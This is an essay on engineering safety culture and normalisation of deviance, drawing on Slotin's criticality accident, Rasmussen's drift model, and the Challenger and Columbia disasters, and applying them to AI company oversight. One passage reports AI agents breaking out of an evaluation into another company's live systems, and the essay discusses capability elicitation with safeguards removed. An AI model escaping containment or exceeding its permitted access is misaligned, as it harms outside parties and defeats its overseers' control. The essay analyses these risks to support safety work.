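# Why engineers push systems to their limits, and how safety culture and review set boundaries on AI development

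## Why engineers test limits, and what safety culture means

Engineers who build bridges, reactors, aircraft or software need to know how much a design can withstand, and they often find out by loading it until it fails. Accident researchers describe how organisations under pressure to save money and effort also move closer to the point of failure year after year, usually without anyone deciding that they should. Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine what an organisation does when safety conflicts with speed, cost or ambition. The term comes from the nuclear industry, which adopted it after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) governance have since borrowed it, along with much older research on why careful people have accidents.

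### Slotin's experiment

Many of the questions in that older work had already come up in 1946 at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. On 21 May Louis Slotin, a Canadian physicist who had assembled the core of the first bomb, was showing colleagues how to bring a ball of plutonium almost to criticality, the state in which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. Beryllium reflects neutrons back into the plutonium, so the reaction strengthens as two half-shells of beryllium close around the ball. Slotin kept the shells apart with a screwdriver. According to the National Park Service's *Slotin Building*, his hand slipped and the shells came together. But the security guard, whose account is in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*, remembered the screwdriver slipping as Slotin pried the shells apart to remove spacers. There was a blue flash and a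 wave of heat. Slotin knocked the shells apart almost at once, and died of radiation sickness nine days later.

Nine months earlier, Slotin's co-worker Harry Daghlian had dropped a block of tungsten carbide, another neutron reflector, during a similar experiment with the same core, and the accident killed him. Enrico Fermi had also warned Slotin that he would be "dead within a year" if he carried on, according to The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016).

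*Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reprints a report that Raemer Schreiber, a physicist working on the other side of the room, wrote a week after the accident. A colleague who was going to run experiments in Slotin's absence had asked for a demonstration. Slotin said he had no suitable materials, then remembered that the cores for the coming bomb tests at Bikini were in the room, and offered to do it "in about two minutes". Schreiber replied that he would leave in that case, but would stay if Slotin took half an hour. He wrote that he was joking, since they all trusted Slotin's judgement. Another colleague, Philip Morrison, described the afternoon in a letter to a friend as the "usual hasty and not-much planned experiment".

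Schreiber would not call Slotin negligent. The instruments were running, Slotin had put in wedges to catch the shell if it slipped, which failed, and everyone who knew enough to object had kept quiet. After Daghlian's death the laboratory had made one new rule, against running dangerous experiments alone. Slotin followed it, and all seven other people present received a dose of radiation. Schreiber therefore expected little from more rules. He wanted several people to see each plan well in advance, each with the power to veto it, and observers at each assembly to stop anything they thought hazardous. He also said that anyone who was no longer nervous about the work should move to another job. Malenfant, writing half a century later, blamed managers for not requiring effective controls even after three earlier accidents.

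The laboratory's deputy director suspended all assembly by hand until Los Alamos had a building for doing it by remote control. After that, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014), operators used remote-controlled machines. Accidental bursts of radiation continued there through the 1950s, but the operators now sat well away from the metal, and none of them received a serious dose. Schreiber had also seen a risk in remote operation. In the hand-run version, a person had done the shutting off ("Slotin was that safety device"), so a remotely run assembly with no fast shut-off might turn a burst into a real explosion.

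### Two meanings of "pushing limits"

Pushing a system to its limits can mean two activities with opposite effects on risk. Engineers can test a system to find where it fails, by loading a beam until it cracks or attacking software until they break in, so that they can protect people from the conditions that cause failure. An organisation can also run a working system ever closer to its failure point to save money or time, which puts people in danger.

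Both can happen in the same experiment. Criticality experiments were tests in the protective sense, because the laboratory needed to know how much plutonium, in what surroundings, would start a chain reaction, so that people who stored, machined and shipped the metal could stay below that amount. But Slotin did them quickly and by hand, using a screwdriver to keep the assembly from closing, which left almost no safety margin.

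AI companies have a practice with the same double character, called capability elicitation. It means testing an AI model to find the most it can do, often with its usual safeguards switched off. When a model refuses to help with an attack on a computer network, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have helped. A half-hearted test gives a low score, which the company may mistake for evidence of safety. So evaluators remove the refusals, give the model tools, allow it many attempts and adjust the set-up until the score stops rising. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, counts this as good practice in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies. The index's reviewers look at how openly companies disclose their elicitation methods for dangerous capabilities, and the report credits Anthropic with "strong elicitation".

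During such a test, however, the model runs at full strength with its safeguards off, and only its containment keeps it from the outside world. In July 2026 containment failed at OpenAI, when agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line) broke out of an evaluation and into another company's live systems. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) cite the incident in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* as a sign that the concern is no longer hypothetical. Containment has to hold against a capability that nobody has measured yet, since measuring it is the purpose of the test. Better discipline can reduce this circularity but probably cannot remove it.

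### Curiosity, temperament and pressure

In *To Engineer Is Human* (1985), Henry Petroski, a civil engineer at Duke University, gave a sympathetic account of the urge to test. He treated a design as a hypothesis that a structure will stand, which success confirms only weakly. A bridge that has stood for thirty years may have a large safety margin or almost none, and nobody can tell which by looking. Engineers learn more from a collapse than from bridges that stay up, because a collapse shows where the margin was. Petroski also warned that a long run of successes tempts designers to trim each new structure a little further. His account fits best where a failure does limited damage, as on a test rig or in a single building, and the profession can learn from it.

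In a 1993 article, the sociologist Trevor Pinch argued that every test rests on a claim that the test conditions are similar enough to conditions of use for the result to carry over. Somebody has to judge that similarity, and people with different stakes in the outcome may judge it differently. A test of the wrong conditions protects nobody and can do harm by reassuring people. Similarly, Barkett and colleagues point out that AI systems have repeatedly done well on benchmarks, the standard question sets companies use to score their models, while behaving in worrying ways that the benchmarks could not detect.

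Neither of these accounts covers the desire to work on an attractive problem. On that subject, writers on technology usually quote J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, who told a hearing on his security clearance in 1954 that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He said that people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. People quote this as a builder's confession, which it partly is, but Oppenheimer had also chaired the committee that advised against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb in 1949. He gave up his resistance after a much better design appeared in 1951. The episode is evidence that an attractive problem can weaken a builder's objections, but it is one man's memory under hostile questioning and can't support a general theory of engineers.

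The way the laboratory arranged its work explains why nobody stopped Slotin better than his temperament does. Fermi had warned him, and he did a dangerous experiment casually because he was very good at it. But Daghlian, a different man, had died from the same core, and Morrison could call the experiment "usual". The laboratory had no written plan for anyone to read and nobody whose job was to object. It also had a habit of speed left over from the war. The New Yorker points out that the war had put expediency ahead of safety and that the speed was no longer necessary by May 1946. Pressure on the day therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and the habits formed under wartime pressure seem to have outlasted it.

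Barkett and colleagues argue for a strongly structural explanation, building on normalisation of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how a group comes to accept a departure from its own standard as normal because nothing bad has happened yet. In their reading, the people who made the fatal decisions in past disasters sincerely believed they were safe, and an AI company could complete every one of its safety processes and still drift towards failure. In all three disasters they examine, insiders had raised concerns through the proper channels and their superiors had overruled them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that engineers are by nature the ones who push systems to their limits.

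Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them so thoroughly. The cases are good evidence of how drift operates, but the researchers grant that they cannot show how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of thirty-three studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found the same dynamics in every sector. The review is stronger evidence that drift is common, but it does not explain why many organisations under similar pressure have no disaster. Individual people may well be part of the answer.

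### Rasmussen's model of drift

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, studied industrial accidents for decades at Risø National Laboratory. To explain how pressure can lead to accidents, Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured people at work as moving within a space with three boundaries. The organisation fails economically beyond one, and the workload is more than people will accept beyond another. He called the third, which matters for safety, the boundary of functionally acceptable performance. If people cross it irreversibly, there may be an accident.

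Inside the space, people have considerable freedom, because no instruction settles every detail of a job. They keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compared to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Two pressures push this otherwise random movement towards the safety boundary. Managers press for efficiency, which moves the work away from economic failure, and everybody looks for easier ways to do a task, which moves it away from overload. This drift doesn't require a taste for danger, but Rasmussen did list "joy of exploration" with workload and cost among the things that guide people's choices, so the sweetness Oppenheimer described has a small place in the model.

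Safety campaigns create what Rasmussen called a counter gradient, which pushes against the constant pressure to cut costs and effort. They teach people to treat a line short of the real boundary as the limit, and the gap between the two is the margin for error. Rasmussen thought a campaign works only while it continues, because that pressure never lets up, so the struggle for a good safety culture "will never end".

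People could stop short of the boundary if they could see it, but Rasmussen explains that a standard safety measure hides it from them. Hazardous plants have several layers of defence so that no single failure causes an accident, which means that when somebody breaches one layer, nothing happens. Whether a shortcut is safe depends on which other layers other people have already breached, in departments that the person taking it may never visit. Layered defences therefore tend to deteriorate unnoticed when saving money takes priority.

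Rasmussen's example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after it sailed with its bow doors open. He traced the accident to extra equipment that made the ship less stable, overloaded trucks, too many passengers, a transfer to a port whose berth required a different docking procedure, and schedule pressure. Each decision made sense to the people who made it. After such an accident, investigators can nearly always find somebody near the end of the chain of events who broke a rule. Rasmussen argued that without that person's mistake, another would have triggered the accident at some other time.

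He doubted that widening the margin alone would work, because people adapt to a wider margin and use it up. He preferred to find the boundary, make it visible to the people doing the work and let them practise near it. He suggested that working close to a known boundary may be safer than keeping a large margin that erodes unpredictably under pressure. This is the argument for testing to failure applied to daily operations, and it depends on someone being able to find the boundary without crossing it.

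How engineers can manage safety depends on the hazard. Rasmussen wrote that safety staff can work from statistics for frequent small injuries, while designers of aircraft and hotels learn from the latest crash or fire. Nobody can wait for data on something like a reactor meltdown, so the design has to rest on a predictive model of how an accident would unfold. He drew the accepted frequency of accidents as inversely proportional to their size, so a society tolerates a loss ten times larger about a tenth as often. AI developers have no predictive model of comparable quality for the worst outcomes that some of them warn about. They learn mostly from tests and incidents, the method Rasmussen assigned to small and medium-sized accidents.

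Rasmussen presented this as a diagram, without equations. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a 2017 conference paper, turned it into a system dynamics model, meaning a set of quantities and feedback loops that a computer steps forward through time. In a variety of scenarios, the simulated organisation behaved as Rasmussen had described. When it was under pressure to perform better, its boundary of acceptable performance drifted until the organisation was "flirting with the margin" at a very high risk of catastrophe. This shift in the accepted limit is easy to miss in the original diagram. The simulation shows that the mechanisms Rasmussen described produce the drift he claimed when combined, but not that real companies have those mechanisms in those strengths.

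AI companies use several checks that could counter this drift. A red team is a group that a company asks to attack or misuse a system to find faults before release. Staged release means giving access to a system in steps, by size, feature or type of user, with a decision before each step. Independent oversight is review by people who do not answer to those whose work they judge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes third-party assessment of the leading AI companies' safety and security practices as a form of this oversight.

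### Safety culture and its doubters

Checks of this kind work only if people act on the results, and whether they do depends on their organisation's culture. The Chernobyl reactor exploded during a test of whether a turbine could keep the cooling pumps going as it ran down. Operators had disabled several of the reactor's protections to run the test. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used the phrase "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the accident. Its 1991 report, INSAG-4, defined the phrase as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which ensure that, as an overriding priority, "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance".

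The wording covers organisations as well as individuals, so a plant cannot meet it by hiring conscientious operators without changing how it makes budget decisions. The group asked policy-makers and managers for commitments, and asked individual staff for a questioning attitude, a careful approach to the task and open communication. It also admitted that attitudes are intangible and that assessors have to infer them from visible signs. An appendix lists questions to help them do this.

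Criticality accidents, the kind that killed Slotin, have become very rare. The last one in the United States was in 1978 and the last reported anywhere was in 1999, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020). The society credits a "healthy questioning attitude", but also written standards, better hazard assessment, sturdier design, shared lessons, closer oversight and more formal operations. Nobody can separate the effect of culture from the effects of these other changes. The last American accident also came thirteen years before INSAG-4.

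Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, doubted that safety culture alone could prevent accidents in some technologies. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some serious accidents will eventually happen, however careful the staff are, in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too fast for anyone to work out what is going on.

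Perrow's leading example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, in which a valve stuck open and the operators, faced with contradictory instrument readings, misunderstood the reactor's condition and acted on that misunderstanding. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact. Perrow also thought that complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and that an organisation could not have both. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

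Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley looked for organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, and found very few serious accidents in work that looked both complex and tightly coupled. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from disasters in other industries, says that such high-reliability organisations actively manage the known weaknesses of their equipment and spread responsibility for safety widely while keeping it clear who is accountable for a decision. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described these organisations' habits of mind. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify and commitment to resilience among them. On a carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor may suspend operations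 without asking a superior. This answers part of Perrow's point about authority and is close to what Schreiber had asked for in 1946.

The two views are hard to test against each other. If a complex system runs for years without an accident, a follower of Perrow can say that the accident has yet to come. The Berkeley group took a good record as a sign of reliability, but a drifting organisation can have a good record too. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tried to decide between the two views using the history of American nuclear weapons, where he had expected the high-reliability view to do well. He found so many near-accidents that he ended up closer to Perrow's view.

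The comparison may also not apply to AI companies. Carrier crews repeat the same operations thousands of times on equipment that changes slowly. As Barkett and colleagues observe, none of the leading AI laboratories is much more than a decade old, and their products change every few months.

The nuclear industry's idea of safety culture has spread to AI policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes researchers who recommend a strong organisational safety culture, and one who wants developers to demonstrate in advance that their activities keep certain risks below set thresholds. The second proposal would put the burden of proof on developers, so work would stop unless they showed it was safe, rather than go ahead unless someone showed it was unsafe. *Unsafe at any AUC* cautions against treating culture as a component to install. Culture influences which safety actions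 people consider possible and legitimate, but people still have to take those actions.

### Measuring culture at AI companies

Outsiders have mostly had to judge AI companies by their documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' safety frameworks, the published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and gave separate marks for "risk culture" and "speak-up culture". xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, received 50% for risk culture and 75% for speak-up culture. The speak-up mark was based on statements that employees could report concerns anonymously and had whistleblower protection. The risk culture mark included credit for a plan to survey employees, but the quoted plan was to ask them for forecasts of AI progress, not whether they felt able to stop a launch.

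The Future of Life Institute's index is meant to look beyond companies' documents to their practices. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gave seven outside experts evidence on nine companies, collected up to 3 June, and asked them to grade each company on 37 indicators. The indicator closest to culture covers whether employees feel they can safely raise safety concerns, based on leaders' behaviour, third-party evidence and past incidents. It is part of the governance and accountability domain, in which Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. Four companies failed in this domain, including xAI, where the report found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

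The F and the 75% should be compared with caution, because the domain also covers legal structure and the two exercises were several months apart. Still, the contrast suggests that the wording of a policy determines little about how a company behaves. Meta is a clearer example because both findings come from the same index. Its whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the report criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

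The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and cannot independently verify what companies tell it. It also says that its focus on documented practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, and 16 of the survey's 35 questions were about whistleblowing policies. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition. Reviewers choose how to weigh the indicators within a domain, so the grades are more expert opinion than measurement. The institute also has its own position, and one indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

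Mistral, the French company that came last in July 2026, raised a different objection. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the method penalises firms that publish their models for others to adapt, because the businesses that deploy those models add the safety controls themselves. This objection has some merit for grades on safeguards, but much less for a question about whether Mistral's own staff can raise a concern. Mistral also did not return the survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies, but outsiders cannot check this from published material.

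## Challenger and Columbia: how known faults came to be accepted

The American space shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two of those flights killed everyone on board, fourteen people in all. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, because a piece of insulating foam had knocked a hole in its wing during launch. Engineers had known about both faults for years. Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance from the first accident and later helped to investigate the second.

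### The O-rings

Each booster came to the launch site in segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected that hot gas would never touch the rings, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission, after its chairman). NASA also required in writing that such a subsystem survive the failure of any single part.

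In 1977, before the shuttle had flown, engineers filled a steel booster case with water at one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the joint, but the joint opened by up to 0.052 inches, enough to cast doubt on whether the backup ring would seal. Thiokol did not think this mattered much. Leon Ray, an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". Ray drafted two more memos, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979, and the commission found no reply to either. The design stayed in use, and flights began to damage the joints.

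| When | What engineers found | What the programme did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981, second flight | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Left the damage out of the next flight's readiness review |
| December 1982 | Tests convinced Marshall's managers that the backup ring could stop working once the joint opened | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one, a week before the sixth flight |
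| February 1984, tenth flight | Erosion in two joints | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and accepted it because a ring with a 0.095-inch cut had sealed in the laboratory |
| January 1985, fifteenth flight, the coldest so far | Soot beyond the primary rings, and the first heat damage to a backup ring | Judged the risk acceptable |
| April 1985, seventeenth flight | A primary ring that had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, with erosion of its backup | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

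Each of these decisions had a technical argument behind it, and each loosened the standard for the next. At first NASA and Thiokol expected no damage. By 1984 they accepted damage below a calculated maximum, with a margin of about 5%. When a ring then eroded to nearly twice that maximum, Thiokol and Marshall blamed a weak leak check on that particular joint and kept flying. The booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, agreed with a commissioner's suggestion that the limit had gone up along with the damage.

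The leak check itself contributed to the damage. Before a flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they held. The programme raised the pressure of this test in stages to 200 pounds per square inch, because at lower pressures the insulating putty could hide a bad seal. But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and during launch the holes focused jets of hot gas on the rings. The share of flights with damage to the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Both organisations knew about this side effect but kept the higher pressure because they wanted a reliable test.

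Details were also lost as reports moved up to senior reviewers. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol prepared a detailed analysis that named low temperature as a factor. The version for NASA's top-level review was a single chart that didn't mention temperature. NASA's system for tracking anomalies followed only problems outside previous experience, so erosion stopped counting as an anomaly once it had happened often enough.

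Some engineers were becoming more worried. Thiokol tested how quickly a squeezed O-ring springs back when the metal pressing on it moves away. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. A booster joint opens within about half a second of ignition. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, wrote to Thiokol's vice-president for engineering that a failure of the joint could mean "loss of human life". The company set up a task force, but other departments kept delaying it, and in October one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, began a report with the word "HELP!" In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although the task force had not found a fix. Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, told the chairman he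 did so because he was asked to.

### The night before the launch

The forecast for the morning of 28 January was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). On the evening of the 27th, Thiokol's engineers in Utah joined a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and at the launch site in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with the rings below 53°F. The Rogers Commission later took testimony from most of the main participants.

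George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old rules, and that the shuttle might have to wait until April. Someone asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, and he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had left much more soot and that it was "black just like coal". He had photographs to support this, but not the formula his listeners wanted.

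The evidence was inconclusive, so the decision depended on who had the burden of proof. NASA's procedures placed it on the people who wanted to fly, since every contractor had to certify in writing that its part of the shuttle was ready. Under that rule, "we don't know" would have been enough to stop the launch, but during the teleconference it became a reason to go ahead.

Thiokol's people asked for five minutes off the call and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through their case again until they saw that nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, the senior manager in the room, Jerry Mason, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and he later told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall it was ready to fly, but that on this evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready".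 He had not noticed until days later that the burden of proof had shifted.

When Thiokol came back with a recommendation to launch, Marshall's shuttle manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke. In Florida, Thiokol's senior representative, Allan McDonald, kept arguing for a delay, but the managers there told him it was not his concern. The Rogers Commission noted in a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program" that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference. Reinartz decided not to take the matter to the next level, so the launch director, Gene Thomas, never heard about it. Thomas testified that he would not have launched if he had known.

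### Rule-following or a knowing gamble

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that the people involved had mostly followed the rules. She had expected to find misconduct, and the waivers looked like evidence of it. But a waiver at NASA was a formal procedure, with an analysis and signatures, for accepting a risk that engineers could not remove. The people working on the joint examined each new piece of damage, explained it, recorded the explanation and accepted the risk in the approved way. Each acceptance became the baseline for judging the next piece of damage. The bad signs arrived one at a time, mixed in with flights on which the rings looked fine. In her account, schedule pressure also mattered because it shaped what seemed reasonable long before anyone weighed safety against delay. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, lists rule-following,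 production pressure and allegiance to hierarchy among the features of the culture that led to the accident.

The rival account is that managers knew the joint was dangerous and gambled on it to protect the schedule. The commission partly supported this account. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, summarises the commission's conclusion that managers "had known (or should have known)" of the hazard and failed to prevent a predictable accident. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported the commission's concern that NASA was downgrading safety work while pressure to launch more often mounted. The commission also found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

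The testimony supports Vaughan on what people believed, and does not suggest that a small group hid a danger it understood. The NASA official who signed the 1983 waiver said that he and his colleagues had considered the boosters among "the least worrisome things" in the programme. Boisjoly himself had accepted flying in normal temperatures, and the chart he used that evening also set out the reasons for continuing to fly. McDonald, who argued hardest in Florida, had signed the December letter that asked NASA to close the O-ring problem.

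Her claim that they kept to the rules is less well supported. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and Marshall didn't. The 1981 erosion never received a tracking number, though other flight anomalies did. Mulloy told the commission that everyone had known about the O-ring problem from the review records, but the commissioners found no mention of it in the reviews for Challenger's last flight. Mulloy did have a case about the teleconference, because no launch rule covered joint temperature and so he saw no violation to report.

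NASA also had little to gain from deliberately trading safety for schedule. Early that evening Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon, when it would be warmer. A manager who believed that the joint might well fail is unlikely to have risked the shuttle to save a few hours. Mulloy, however, was thinking about every cold day for the rest of the winter, which is why he asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. The schedule seems to have affected how much proof he demanded from the engineers, but he does not seem to have decided to accept a danger he believed in. For the years up to 1985, Vaughan's explanation fits the documents better than the idea of a deliberate trade does. For the night before the launch, her explanation must also include the pressure on Thiokol from NASA, an important customer that had made its displeasure plain.

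Thiokol, the contractor, was under competitive pressure before the Challenger disaster. It had won the work mainly on price, and in July 1985 Boisjoly warned his managers that NASA might give the work to a competitor if they did not fix the seals. *Organizational Risks*, part of an overview of catastrophic AI risks, uses Challenger as an example of a disaster without competitive pressure because the space race was largely over, but that reasoning only considers competition between nations.

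### What 24 safe flights prove

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, thought Mulloy's appeal to 24 successful flights was close to worthless as evidence. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. By management's estimate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

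Estimates of the risk from the main engines varied similarly. NASA's management put the chance that they would cause a failure at 1 in 100,000, engineers at Marshall at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Engineers at the company that made the engines said 1 in 10,000, so engineers disagreed with one another as well as with management. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid rocket flights, 121 had failed, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature design, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA's officials replied that a vehicle with people on board was different, and that its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

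The shuttle's 24 successful flights were only weak evidence for management's estimate of the risk over the engineers'. If the engineers were right that each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, and the flights were independent, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. If management was right, the chance was 99.98%. NASA's record was therefore likely under either estimate, and someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should end up only 56% confident in management's.

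The same calculation run backwards gives the highest risk consistent with 24 safe flights. If the risk per flight is *p*, the chance of 24 successes is (1 − *p*)²⁴, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.12. So at 95% confidence, 24 safe flights alone rule out only risks above roughly 12% per flight, or one loss in every eight or nine launches. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 100 would take 299 consecutive safe flights, and 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000. NASA lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. Two losses are a small sample, but they are far more consistent with the engineers' figure.

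Treating every flight as a success throws away most of what the flights could teach. Feynman's main point was that the O-rings had come back damaged. Officials had argued that erosion reached only a third of the depth at which a ring fails, and called this a safety factor of three. He compared it to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load. Nobody would say that bridge had a safety factor of three, because its designers never meant the beam to crack.

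Damage was also more common on colder flights, a pattern that nobody had looked for. The charts that managers discussed that night compared the temperatures only of flights with damaged rings, which were scattered between 53°F and 75°F. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The higher leak-check pressure explains part of this, since all four cold flights came after the pressure was raised, but even among those later flights the chance is about 1 in 90. On Challenger's last flight the rings were at 31°F, colder than on any earlier flight.

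Feynman then looked at the main engines and found the same gradual loosening of standards. The original rule was that an engine could run for half as long as two test engines had run without failing. After cracks appeared in turbine blades, the limit became 1,375 seconds, the running time at which engineers had first found a crack. Later tests produced cracks at 1,150 seconds. Some officials then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke. The repeated pattern is good evidence for a structural explanation like Vaughan's, because Mulloy and his colleagues were not involved with the turbine blades.

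### Columbia

NASA redesigned the booster joint, and it caused no more accidents. But the shuttle had another fault with a similar history. Its specification prohibited the external fuel tank from shedding debris that could damage the orbiter, whose heat shield could not withstand serious impacts. Foam came off the tank from the first flight onwards, and engineers could see it on about four-fifths of the flights with usable pictures. Technicians repaired the dents between flights, and NASA came to treat foam as a maintenance job rather than a safety problem. In October 2002 a large piece from one particular spot on the tank hit a booster. Managers declined to classify it as an in-flight anomaly and kept launching.

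On Columbia's flight in January 2003, foam from the same spot hit the left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but the images were too blurred to show any damage. They tried three separate ways to have the military photograph the wing in orbit. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, called off the request after she could not find anyone with a formal requirement for the pictures. The engineers were expected to show evidence of serious damage first, which they could not get without the pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recognised the same reversal of the usual burden of proof as in 1986, with engineers having to prove that the situation was unsafe.

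The engineers had no pictures, so they used a computer model calibrated on fragments hundreds of times smaller than the one that hit the wing. Managers concluded that the crew was not in danger. After the accident, the board had engineers fire a block of foam at a real wing panel, and it made a hole about 16 inches across. The board also asked NASA whether it could have saved the crew if it had known about the damage. NASA answered that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been very risky but possible.

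The board blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. It found that the agency, under pressure from shrinking budgets and a fixed date for completing the core of the space station, had gone back to treating past success as a substitute for engineering proof. It also said that the causes of Challenger had never been fully fixed. These findings strongly support Vaughan's theory, but they are not fully independent of it, because *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. The evidence for the cancelled request for pictures does not depend on her theory, since it comes from e-mails and meeting records.

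### An authority outside the programme

Before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, the managers who decided whether a fault was acceptable also had to keep to a schedule and a budget. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore recommended an independent technical authority. It would maintain the technical standards, be the only body that could waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each launch was ready. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

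NASA created such an authority under its chief engineer in 2005 and reorganised it a year later. The agency now has separate lines of technical authority for engineering, safety and crew health, which run alongside the management of each programme. People in these lines can take a disagreement as far as NASA's administrator.

They used that route in June 2006. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching Discovery because they thought foam on one part of the tank could still cause serious damage. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if the heat shield was damaged. Scolese and O'Connor accepted this and did not appeal, and Discovery flew safely. NASA's system was weaker than the board's design, which would have let the technical authority withhold its approval.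 Even so, the objection reached the top of the agency in writing, with the objectors' names on it, whereas the objection to launching Challenger in 1986 had stopped two levels below.

The shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia without another loss. By the arithmetic above, that record rules out only a risk above about 13% per flight, so it can't show that the reform worked. NASA had also changed the tank and begun inspecting the heat shield in orbit, which probably reduced the risk more than the reform did.

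Boeing's Starliner capsule is a more recent and mixed case. In June 2024 NASA launched two astronauts in it with a helium leak that engineers had found and managers had judged acceptable. More leaks appeared in flight and several thrusters failed. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring the crew home, but NASA's engineers could not agree that it was safe, so NASA sent it back empty. This time NASA treated uncertainty as a reason not to fly the crew, which had always been the intent of its procedures. The capsule landed without trouble, and supporters of either decision could cite the landing in their favor.

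### Known weaknesses in AI products

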